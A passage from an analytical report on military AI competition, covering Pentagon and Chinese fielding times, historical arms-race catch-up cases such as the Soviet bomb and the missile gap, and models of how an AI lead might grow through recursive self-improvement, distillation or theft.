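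Argumenty i Fakty's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian newspaper article, appears to describe the same projects. The US Army wants AI sensors on its future XM30 fighting vehicle to spot enemy drones. Special Operations Command is developing software to let drones from different makers work together, the problem that had troubled Replicator. The Marine Corps is testing AI agents that would help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. The most mature example is also one of the oldest. Intelligence agencies already use AI to search satellite images and video for military sites, which is close to what Maven started doing in 2017.

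Ten projects out of 378 are not enough to establish an average fielding time, and GAO did not try to calculate one, but its audit is more useful for explaining delays. The division that helps projects with testing and trustworthy design had filled only three of its ten posts by February. A council where parts of the department could share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO they had problems during that time that more collaboration could have helped solve.

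Officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts while the AI office was being restructured. In November the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems Daily, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Hegseth sees many reviews as obstacles to speed, but GAO points out that the Pentagon created its responsible AI programme partly to speed up adoption, because troops hesitate to use systems they do not trust.

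### Two million users

GenAI.mil has spread very quickly. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) covers its growth between December 2025 and June 2026. Constantin called the 1.5 million "daily users", but the department usually counts unique users, which would include someone who tried the platform once and never returned. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published in September, gives better evidence of regular use. That weekly figure is roughly two-thirds of the department's three million staff.

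How people use the tool matters more than how many log in. The department's favourite example is an operations order, the document that tells units what to do, which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps wrote for an exercise. Nine writers finished it in six weeks. Officials told Congress that such an order traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months, but the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* quotes an official who said nine to 12 months. Either way, the saving is large if the new order was as good as the old ones, but nobody has published a comparison of their quality.

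Some units build their own tools. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick described how his team worked in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an AI agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The cyber officers then helped spread it. An Army chatbot for recruiters took less than three months to develop, according to the same article. These are officials' own success stories, but they make it hard to argue that armed forces always need years to absorb AI.

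Nearly all of this is unclassified office work. Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend GenAI.mil's models for combat, and the department is developing other systems for classified networks.

### Updates in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone makers release new versions within weeks, but most of those releases improve drones that soldiers already know how to use. Fielding a new kind of weapon takes longer even in Ukraine, because someone has to set up production and train pilots. A four-week update cycle should be compared with the time between versions of Maven, not with the 12 years a major American weapon takes.

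Ukraine also has advantages that come from being at war. Its manufacturers find out within days whether a change works against Russian jamming, and a unit under attack will accept a drone that fails one time in five. A military at peace has to simulate the enemy, and its testers have good reason to be stricter. Hetrick's tent at Fort Campbell puts programmers in close contact with soldiers, as in Ukraine, but it does not reproduce the enemy's response.

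### How fast China fields AI

China has no public auditor like GAO, so outsiders know much less about its delays. In 2022 Major General Cameron Holt, who oversaw contracting for the US Air Force, said that China was acquiring new weapons five to six times as fast as the United States. American officers who want reform at home have a reason to emphasise Chinese speed. It also isn't clear whether Holt meant that China gets each weapon sooner or that it buys more of them.

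Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology have studied China's public contracts. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms makers and research institutes were among the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the organisations with at least two contracts came from outside the traditional defence sector.

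The PLA can evidently buy from newer commercial firms, which should shorten the early steps. But contract notices show what the PLA buys, not when a unit begins to use it, and they omit secret contracts. Comparing the date of a Chinese contract with the date when American troops start using a system would therefore be a mistake.

Chinese military writers are often pessimistic about their own side. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found concerns about collecting and managing military data, about sensors and communications networks, and about whether commanders could trust AI systems. American programme managers would recognise many of these problems. The writers may exaggerate these problems to attract funding, and articles written before ChatGPT's release may be out of date.

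The PLA also has personnel problems. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, wrote in 2019 that Chinese military newspapers complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some officers could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. An officer who struggles to make decisions may find AI attractive, but he will also find it hard to tell when its advice is wrong. The PLA has not fought a recent war, so it has fewer opportunities to discover such weaknesses.

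Access to models is probably a smaller obstacle in China, because a PLA unit can run the leading open Chinese models on its own servers, while American forces need an agreement with the developer to use the best closed ones. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Reuters later reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle using DeepSeek's AI that February. By March, Chinese military hospitals were also using DeepSeek. As in America, the military was quick to adopt AI for support work, but neither the vehicle at its unveiling nor Agent Network at its launch was a fielded capability.

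None of this gives a reliable average for how long China takes to field a system. China may well be faster than the United States with drones, given its factories, and slower with systems that need combat data or commanders willing to delegate.

### Whether access counts as fielding

Suppose the United States is six months ahead in models and takes 24 months to field one, while China takes 15. The American lead in fielded capability is the model lead plus China's fielding time minus America's, or 6 + 15 − 24 = −3 months, so China fields the capability first. If the United States could cut its fielding time to one month, its lead would be 6 + 15 − 1 = 20 months. On these invented numbers, meeting Hegseth's 30-day order would add far more to the fielded lead than any plausible improvement in the model lead.

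But the second calculation is misleading if the one month covers only access to a model, because China's figure still includes everything it has to do before its troops can use the capability. If Chinese units can also get a new model within a month, the lead in access is 6 + 1 − 1 = 6 months, the same as the lead in models. Troops who have access still need training before the capability is fielded.

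A more realistic calculation divides the American 24 months into seven for getting access to the model and 17 for everything after. The 30-day order cuts the seven months to one, so the total falls to 18 and the fielded lead becomes 6 + 15 − 18 = 3 months. This change in procedure would put the United States first instead of second. But the order might save nothing if data collection happens at the same time as access and takes longer.

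For office work, getting access to a model is nearly the same as fielding it, since a clerk can open a chatbot and get some benefit the same day. This may also be largely true of some cyber operations, where a skilled team already has the networks and procedures it needs. For a targeting system or a drone swarm, access is only an early step, so the 30-day target is almost no help in estimating when a brigade could rely on either one in battle.

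The most uncertain number in these calculations is China's fielding time. If it could be anywhere from 9 to 30 months, and the other figures in the first example stay the same, the American fielded lead could be anywhere from −9 to 12 months. That 21-month range is more than twice the largest recent estimate of the lead in models.

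## How fast rivals caught up in earlier weapons competitions

Rivals have taken anywhere from a few months to more than 30 years to catch up with a new weapon. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the gap between the leader and its nearest rival in six Cold War competitions at about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, four for satellites, one for human spaceflight, four for the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and 60 for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. He concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. Governments at the time often badly misjudged how long a lead would last, or even who had it.

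### How long the leads lasted

Some of Bostrom's figures depend on which event counts as catching up. He gives a one-month lag for human spaceflight, counting from Yuri Gagarin's orbit in April 1961 to Alan Shepard's flight in May, but Shepard did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth ten months after Gagarin. The table below omits the two space races and adds three other weapons.

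| Weapon | Leader | Nearest rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 36 months |
| ICBM, first successful flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, December 1957 or November 1958 | 4 or 15 months |
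| Multiple-warhead missile, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |
| Dreadnought battleship, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | About 3 years |
| Laser-guided bomb, in use | United States, 1968 | Soviet Union, mid-1970s | Roughly 7 years |
| Stealth aircraft, in service | United States, 1983 (F-117) or 2005 (F-22) | China, 2017 (J-20) | 34 or 12 years |

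The Soviet lag on the hydrogen bomb is the hardest to measure because it depends on which Soviet test you count. The CIA's historians, quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, put the gap at "a scant nine months". They counted to August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its power from fusion. Bostrom's figure of 36 months fits a count to November 1955, when the Soviets first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one, a design that can be made far more powerful than the 1953 bomb. But the Soviets were hardly behind in usable weapons, because the American device of 1952 was the size of a small building, while the Soviet one of 1953 could fit in a bomber.

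The four-month Soviet lead in ICBM testing is counted up to an American Atlas flight of only about 600 miles. Atlas did not fly its full range until November 1958. Even so, both countries had their first few missiles ready to fire around the end of 1959, so the Soviet Union's lead in testing gave it almost no lead in deployment.

A rival can also match a first test long before it matches an arsenal. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say the United States lost much of its nuclear advantage in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb and then more than ten to build a force that largely cancelled out the American one.

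Stealth, which makes an aircraft hard to detect by radar, is the main exception to Bostrom's figure of a few years for rivals to catch up. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) puts the American lead from the F-117 at more than four decades, but the F-117 entered service in 1983 and China's J-20 in 2017, a gap of 34 years. The F-22 is a fairer comparison because it and the J-20 are fighters of the same generation. It entered service in 2005, 12 years before the J-20.

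### The Soviet bomb that came early

American estimates of when the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb varied widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientists and engineers could reach America's position in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years.

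The official US forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the new CIA in 1947. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts through declassified records and writes that they became "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 the office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

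The main cause was uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the known high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, some of it more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little even of that. Analysts therefore treated uranium as a limit that neither spies nor captured German scientists could remove. British intelligence used much the same reasoning and forecast January 1951. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals, unknown to Western analysts.

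The CIA had evidence that its figures were wrong. A chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the factory was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much very pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's account. In June 1947 the analysts worked out that the calcium implied two large reactors for making plutonium, but they trusted their estimate that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a project of that size.

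In the same report, the analysts calculated a worst case by assuming that the Soviets had at best just started a small test reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. The first American bomb test came 31 months after that, so they added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950. This calculation was quite close, although Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide. The Soviets had actually started their test reactor in December 1946 and tested their first bomb 32 months later, so the analysts' error was in the starting date, not the interval. They then put much more weight on a later forecast based on uranium.

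The office didn't believe that Soviet spies had learned anything useful from the Manhattan Project. It still held this view in July 1950, four months after a British court convicted the physicist Klaus Fuchs of passing on atomic secrets. It also explained away other signs of progress. In a mid-1949 estimate in the National Security Archive, analysts noted that the Soviets appeared to have finished a plutonium extraction plant, but suggested that they might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract. None of the roughly 80 estimates the office produced between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

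In early September 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. The director of Central Intelligence gave President Truman a carefully worded report on it on 9 September (Burr, 2019). The report, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Report of Surveilance*, offers four possible explanations: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gas from America's own plutonium plant, or waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. On 20 September, CIA analysts again wrote that the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

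### The missile gap

Eight years later, American forecasters made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Many American experts wrongly concluded that it would soon have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who recalled that his colleagues felt they were "again in a desperate race". They feared that the Soviets could use their lead for blackmail or a surprise attack, and wanted the United States to build missiles as fast as possible.

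The National Intelligence Estimates, which combined the views of the CIA and the armed forces, have since been declassified. They show how the expected Soviet force for 1961 shrank:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 500, by 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by the middle of the year |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
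| Actual number | Four at the one operational base, and perhaps a few at the test range |

Ellsberg wrote in his memoir that the commander of America's nuclear bombers and missiles believed in August 1961 that the Soviets had 1,000 ICBMs. By Ellsberg's count, the United States had about 40 at the time, which was more than the Soviets actually had.

Several groups gained from the belief in a Soviet lead. John F. Kennedy used it against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. Missile manufacturers won contracts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the belief let him frighten the West with missiles he didn't have.

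President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union had found very few missile sites. He could not publish the photographs without admitting to the flights, and the photographs covered too little of the country to rule out missiles elsewhere. Those flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2. That August, after about a dozen failures, an American Corona satellite returned a capsule of film. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, further satellites had photographed most of the places where missiles could be, and the estimate of Soviet missiles fell sharply. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, told the public that the United States was well ahead.

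### Why one estimate was too low and the other too high

Both mistakes make more sense once a rival's ability is separated from its choices:

weapons built = number the rival could build × share it chooses to build

In 1949 American analysts underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort, but they thought a shortage of uranium would hold it back. In 1958 analysts may have been roughly right about how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but they had no evidence that the factories were producing that many. If the Soviet Union could have had 500 missiles and had four, it used less than 1 percent of its capacity. Khrushchev had decided to wait for a better model because the first was enormous and took hours to prepare for launch.

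Few people in Washington had lost anything by assuming that the atomic monopoly would last, but after the surprises of 1949 and Sputnik, no analyst wanted to be the next to underestimate the Soviets. An early sign of this shift came in 1953, when the CIA predicted that the Soviet bloc would narrow the West's economic and technological lead over the next 10 to 15 years. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described this forecast as the agency's wildest miscalculation, which is too harsh, since by most estimates the Soviet economy did gain on the American one until about 1970.

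Scientists on the Manhattan Project had also overestimated a rival, years before the missile gap. They feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany had decided in 1942 against a full-scale project.

Estimates of China's AI effort could repeat either mistake. Analysts who count Chinese chips and conclude that China cannot keep up may be repeating the one about uranium, while those who assume that China is racing to superintelligence because it could build a huge data centre may be repeating the one about missiles.

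### What helped rivals catch up

Knowing that a weapon can be built helps a rival a great deal. The Manhattan Project had to try several ways of making bomb material because nobody knew which would work. The Soviets started their main effort knowing that a bomb was possible, and in August 1945 the American government published an official account of how it had organised the work. But this advantage has limits. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that scientists in many countries understood beforehand what an atomic bomb might mean, yet most of those countries did not build one for many years, if ever.

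Espionage saved the Soviets more time. Their first bomb may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to Lyncean Group (2016). But stolen plans are useful only to a country that can carry them out. In the 1970s and 1980s, an American spy ring helped the Soviets learn how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines from a Japanese company, in breach of export controls.

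Germany's strong industrial base helped it catch up with Britain after HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than older battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and its naval leaders ignored early reports about the new design. But German steelmakers already produced excellent armour and guns, and by 1910 or 1911 German companies were building turbines as good as Britain's. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot with about equal accuracy.

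The last cause is know-how that people have never written down, which makes it harder to see. The United States lacked this know-how when it tried to remake a material code-named Fogbank for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records from the 1980s and almost all the experts had retired or left. It took ten years to make the material again.

### Why modern weapons may be harder to copy

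Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this last obstacle has grown so much that history before 1914 is no guide to the present. An imitator's own laboratories, factories and engineers must be good enough to make sense of the foreign weapon, and the knowledge behind the weapon must be transferable. They think growing complexity has made both conditions much rarer.

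A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible conflicts between parts grows much faster than the number of parts, since 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but designers have to find the pairs where they do. Small errors also matter more. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its ability to hide from radar. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35. No single person understands the whole design of such an aircraft, so a spy or a defector can reveal only a small part of it.

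China's J-20 stealth fighter took about 20 years to develop, as long as the F-22, even though China had American technology to copy. Between 2007 and 2011 its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters. It also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 when it entered service. Its shape was easier to detect from the side and rear, and it relied on weak engines, a problem China had not solved despite spending about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. Gilli and Gilli put the saving from copying at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent.

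In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), political scientist Robert Farley objects to comparing the Dreadnought with stealth. The Dreadnought combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of a battleship with only big guns before Britain finished one, whereas stealth required new research. Farley considers precision-guided weapons a better modern parallel because they too combine existing parts, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. He adds that many countries could build cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and even nuclear weapons, and that whether they do is mostly a political choice. If he is right, Gilli and Gilli's argument explains why stealth spreads slowly but does not apply to weapons in general.

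Gilli and Gilli point out in a reply, The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), that the American lead in stealth lasted even though the principles had been public for years. They say that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. This rebuts the view that China needed only the theory, but it doesn't answer Farley's point about simpler weapons.

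Copying can also be valuable even when the result falls short of the best American aircraft. In 2014 an expert told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, that China's weapons had improved mainly because better factories could now use foreign technology, whether bought or stolen. A rival can reduce a weapon's value without copying it, as China can by threatening the airfields that American F-22s fly from.

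Gilli and Gilli's evidence ends in 2018. China has since built hundreds of J-20s and fitted them with its own engines, so the gap has probably narrowed. But according to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force study found that China attributes American success to advanced technology, when the key was using stealth as one part of a larger air campaign. The Air Force has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the history of the aircraft carrier, which Britain invented and other navies learned to use better.

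### Races that are missing from the table

Famous races are a poor sample for estimating how long leads usually last. Historians remember contests between two determined rivals, where the second side was most likely to catch up quickly. When a rival never tried, or gave up, there is no catch-up date to record. Bostrom also mentions much longer gaps, such as the more than 2,000 years that China made silk before anyone else learned how.

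The average catch-up time also looks too short if it leaves out rivals that are still behind. Suppose three rivals caught up after two, three and four years, and a fourth is still behind after 20. The average for the first three is three years, but the average for all four will be at least (2 + 3 + 4 + 20) ÷ 4 = 7.25 years.

Bostrom's six cases are also not independent evidence. All of them involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union used versions of one rocket for its first ICBM, its first satellite and Gagarin's flight. An American delay in building large rockets would have affected all three comparisons. The table above has the same weakness, since five of its seven rows are contests between these two countries.

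### Which of these cases AI resembles

AI models share several features with the weapons that spread quickly. Because anyone can use a capable model, every developer knows that one can be built. Companies and universities publish many of their methods, and the same engineers can work on civilian and military models, much as German steelmakers could supply both railways and battleships. A thief who copies a finished model's file can also use it without the skills of the people who made it, unlike someone trying to reproduce Fogbank or a fighter. He would still need those skills to train a better model.

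Arbel and Tokson count the most advanced chips, like stealth, among the leads that last. A country can understand exactly how a rival trained its model and still lack the chips to do the same. A complete military system may be even harder to copy. An autonomous fighter needs sensors, engines, secure radio links, and pilots or commanders who know what it can do, as well as a good model.

Gilli and Gilli expected their argument to apply to AI. In 2019 they predicted that using AI in weapons would require investment in many fields and a lot of trial and error, and that copying would keep getting harder. This looks wrong so far for general models, because the best Chinese ones have been only about four to nine months behind, but it may still prove right for AI built into complex weapons.

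The length of a past lead also cannot be carried over to AI without allowing for the speed of change, which Fujimoto and Benz list among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A simple way to allow for it is to count generations:

lead in generations = lead in months ÷ months between generations

The United States put the F-15 fighter into service in 1976 and its successor, the F-22, about 30 years later, so a 12-year lead was less than half a generation. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 eight months apart, so a seven-month lead in AI models is almost a full generation, though a new generation of fighters is a much bigger step than a new version of GPT. An air force that catches up after 12 years may still face many of the same enemy aircraft, but an AI developer that catches up after seven months will usually find that the leader has already replaced the model it was trying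 to match.

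## Whether a lead in AI grows or fades

A developer that stays six months behind the leader will reach every level of ability the leader reaches, six months later. Whether its position improves or worsens over the years depends on how AI's abilities grow. If progress slows, a six-month lag will eventually matter very little. If progress keeps speeding up, the same lag could eventually leave the developer as outclassed as Iraq was in the 1991 Gulf War. The breakthrough argument relies on progress continuing to speed up.

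### The same six months on three curves

Suppose one number, *A*, measures the best model's ability, and a better model speeds up work on its successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how *A* then grows. If a model with four times the ability doubles the pace of improvement, *A* grows as the square of time. If a model with twice the ability doubles the pace, growth is exponential. If a model with twice the ability quadruples the pace, *A* grows as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the future date at which the formula reaches infinity.

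Now let a rival follow the same curve six months later:

| Growth | Leader's ability ÷ rival's | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Square of time | (*t* ÷ (*t* − 6))² | 4 at month 12, 1.78 at month 24, 1.23 at month 60 |
| Exponential, doubling every six months | 2 | 2 at every date |
| 1/(*T* − *t*) | 1 + 6 ÷ (*T* − *t*) | 1.25 at 24 months before *T*, 2 at 6 months, 7 at 1 month |

If AI ability grows as the square of time, a rival that starts with a quarter of the leader's ability has 81 percent of it after five years. The rival can wait, even though it remains the same length of time behind. If ability grows exponentially, a rival that starts with half the leader's ability always has half. It never catches up, but it also faces no deadline to act, because its relative position will be the same in ten years as it is today.

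With explosive growth, a rival that stays six months behind the leader has 80 percent of the leader's ability two years before *T* and may see little cause for alarm. One month before *T*, it has only one-seventh. Anyone who watched only the lag would have had no warning of this drop.

Even then, the rival reaches *T* six months after the leader. Growth alone therefore cannot make catching up impossible. The leader would have to stop the rival during those six months, such as by sabotaging its data centres or forcing it to submit.

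These ratios also depend on how one measures ability. Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a rival six months behind a model with 160 points has about 153, which looks like a difference of 5 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which each point multiplies ability by about 2.7, which makes the leader about 1,100 times as capable, though neither number shows how a battle would go.

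Some measures can reach infinity after only a small improvement. A system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right fails once in a hundred tasks. Ord points out that if its success rate rose to 100 percent, the time between failures would be infinite.

### Why an explosion would run out of room

A lead can widen even if there is no date *T*. In one of Ord's examples, ability grows 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. If that pattern continued, a rival six months behind would have about a sixth of the leader's ability after six months and about 2 percent after a year.

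Ord doubts that growth like 1/(*T* − *t*) could last, because every round of improvement takes time. He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI designs faster chips and then runs on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no round can take less than three months, every doubling from the fourth on takes three months, and growth becomes exponential. The speed advantage from a six-month lead then rises from about 1.2 to one at the start to four to one, and stays there.

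Developers can improve the software around a model in seconds, while better training methods take months and a successor to the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. Quick rounds of improvement change only a small part of the system, and Ord expects their gains to run out soon if the rest stays the same.

AI ability may also level off because of limits in chips, training data or intelligence itself. Ord describes a plausible sequence in which growth is exponential at human speed at first, accelerates as AI takes over the research, becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally flattens. If the doubling time falls from 12 months to one month, a six-month lead gives the leader 1.4 times the rival's ability at human speed and 64 times at machine speed. Once growth stops, that advantage disappears if the rival can reach the same level. The leader's advantage could be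 enormous but temporary, which is enough for the breakthrough argument if the leader uses it in time.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. These figures all come from Anthropic itself.

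Almost any technology helps to improve itself a little, as computers do when engineers use them to design computers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model it would if

return to research × extra research per point of ability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The first term is the return on research, which compares growth in output with growth in inputs. Developers' research inputs have roughly tripled each year, and so has algorithmic efficiency, which is how much ability they get from a given amount of computing. The return is therefore about 1. For the last term, the paper estimates that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point would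 have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Anthropic, whose engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. By then, the company's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 percent a point. The engineers would have needed to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

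But the threshold is uncertain. One estimate in the same paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that number changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are therefore growing faster than threefold, the threshold rises. Two of the researchers behind the paper, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point also seems to be rising.

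The recent trend in Epoch's index is a simpler check. The index has risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, while AI took over more of the coding. Steady gains in points mean exponential growth on the scale Cunningham and colleagues use. That growth also required rapidly increasing inputs, so AI so far probably best fits the middle row of the table, where a constant lag neither helps nor hurts the rival over time.

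The future may be different. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two each leading laboratory's workforce, counting AI agents, will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Those agents would need chips for their experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. Without more chips, a hundred thousand new agents would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

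AI may also accelerate only the parts of research where results are easy to check. Even there, software that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration in software and mathematics is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Cyber operations would probably benefit, since researchers can easily check whether an attack works on a test network. Recognising enemy submarines might not, because faster research wouldn't fix the shortage of submarine pictures.

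### Publication, theft and distillation

The lag may not stay constant. Arbel and Tokson think knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. Researchers who change employers also take their knowledge with them.

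Arbel and Tokson consider OpenAI's o1 the most important example. Released in September 2024, it was the company's first reasoning model, a model that uses extra computation to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, but the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors could stop spreading their efforts over less promising ideas. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

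The four months it took to match OpenAI's o1 is about as fast as catching up has been in AI, so it is a poor guide to how long it usually takes. Chinese developers took nine months to match OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index. The o1 case still shows that keeping a method secret gives limited protection once the product is on sale.

Distillation works even when the developer publishes nothing. An imitator sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The student learns from good examples without repeating the expensive search that produced them. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent $600 on such training, starting from a Llama model that had cost Meta $82,000 to train. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) contrasts the two figures, which makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the $600 came on top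 of the $82,000.

According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, few enough to look like a busy customer's. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the accusation. Arbel and Tokson also note that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of distillation, since V3 could have learned to do so from the many ChatGPT answers on the internet.

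Distillation copies a model through its answers, so an imitator cannot copy a model that its developer has not released, and learns little about subjects on which a released model refuses to help. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to station liaisons at AI companies and to get exclusive access to models with important new capabilities for a time before their public release. If Chinese developers had to wait three months longer to start copying, their lag behind the Pentagon's best model might grow by up to three months. But a company that delays a release also delays the revenue that pays for its next chips. Exclusive access is most useful for cyber tools, which skilled teams can use at once, and of little use for a weapon that takes years to field.

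Theft can give a rival more than distillation can, because the thief gets the model itself. Arbel and Tokson argue that models in companies' networked data centres are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in government facilities, and they mention at least one known breach in which outsiders took an AI company's data. Theft would help a rival most during an intelligence explosion. If the rival stole a month-old copy of the leader's model one month before *T*, the leader's advantage would fall from 7:1 to 2:1. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage from superintelligence short-lived.

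### Chips and the rules of November 2026

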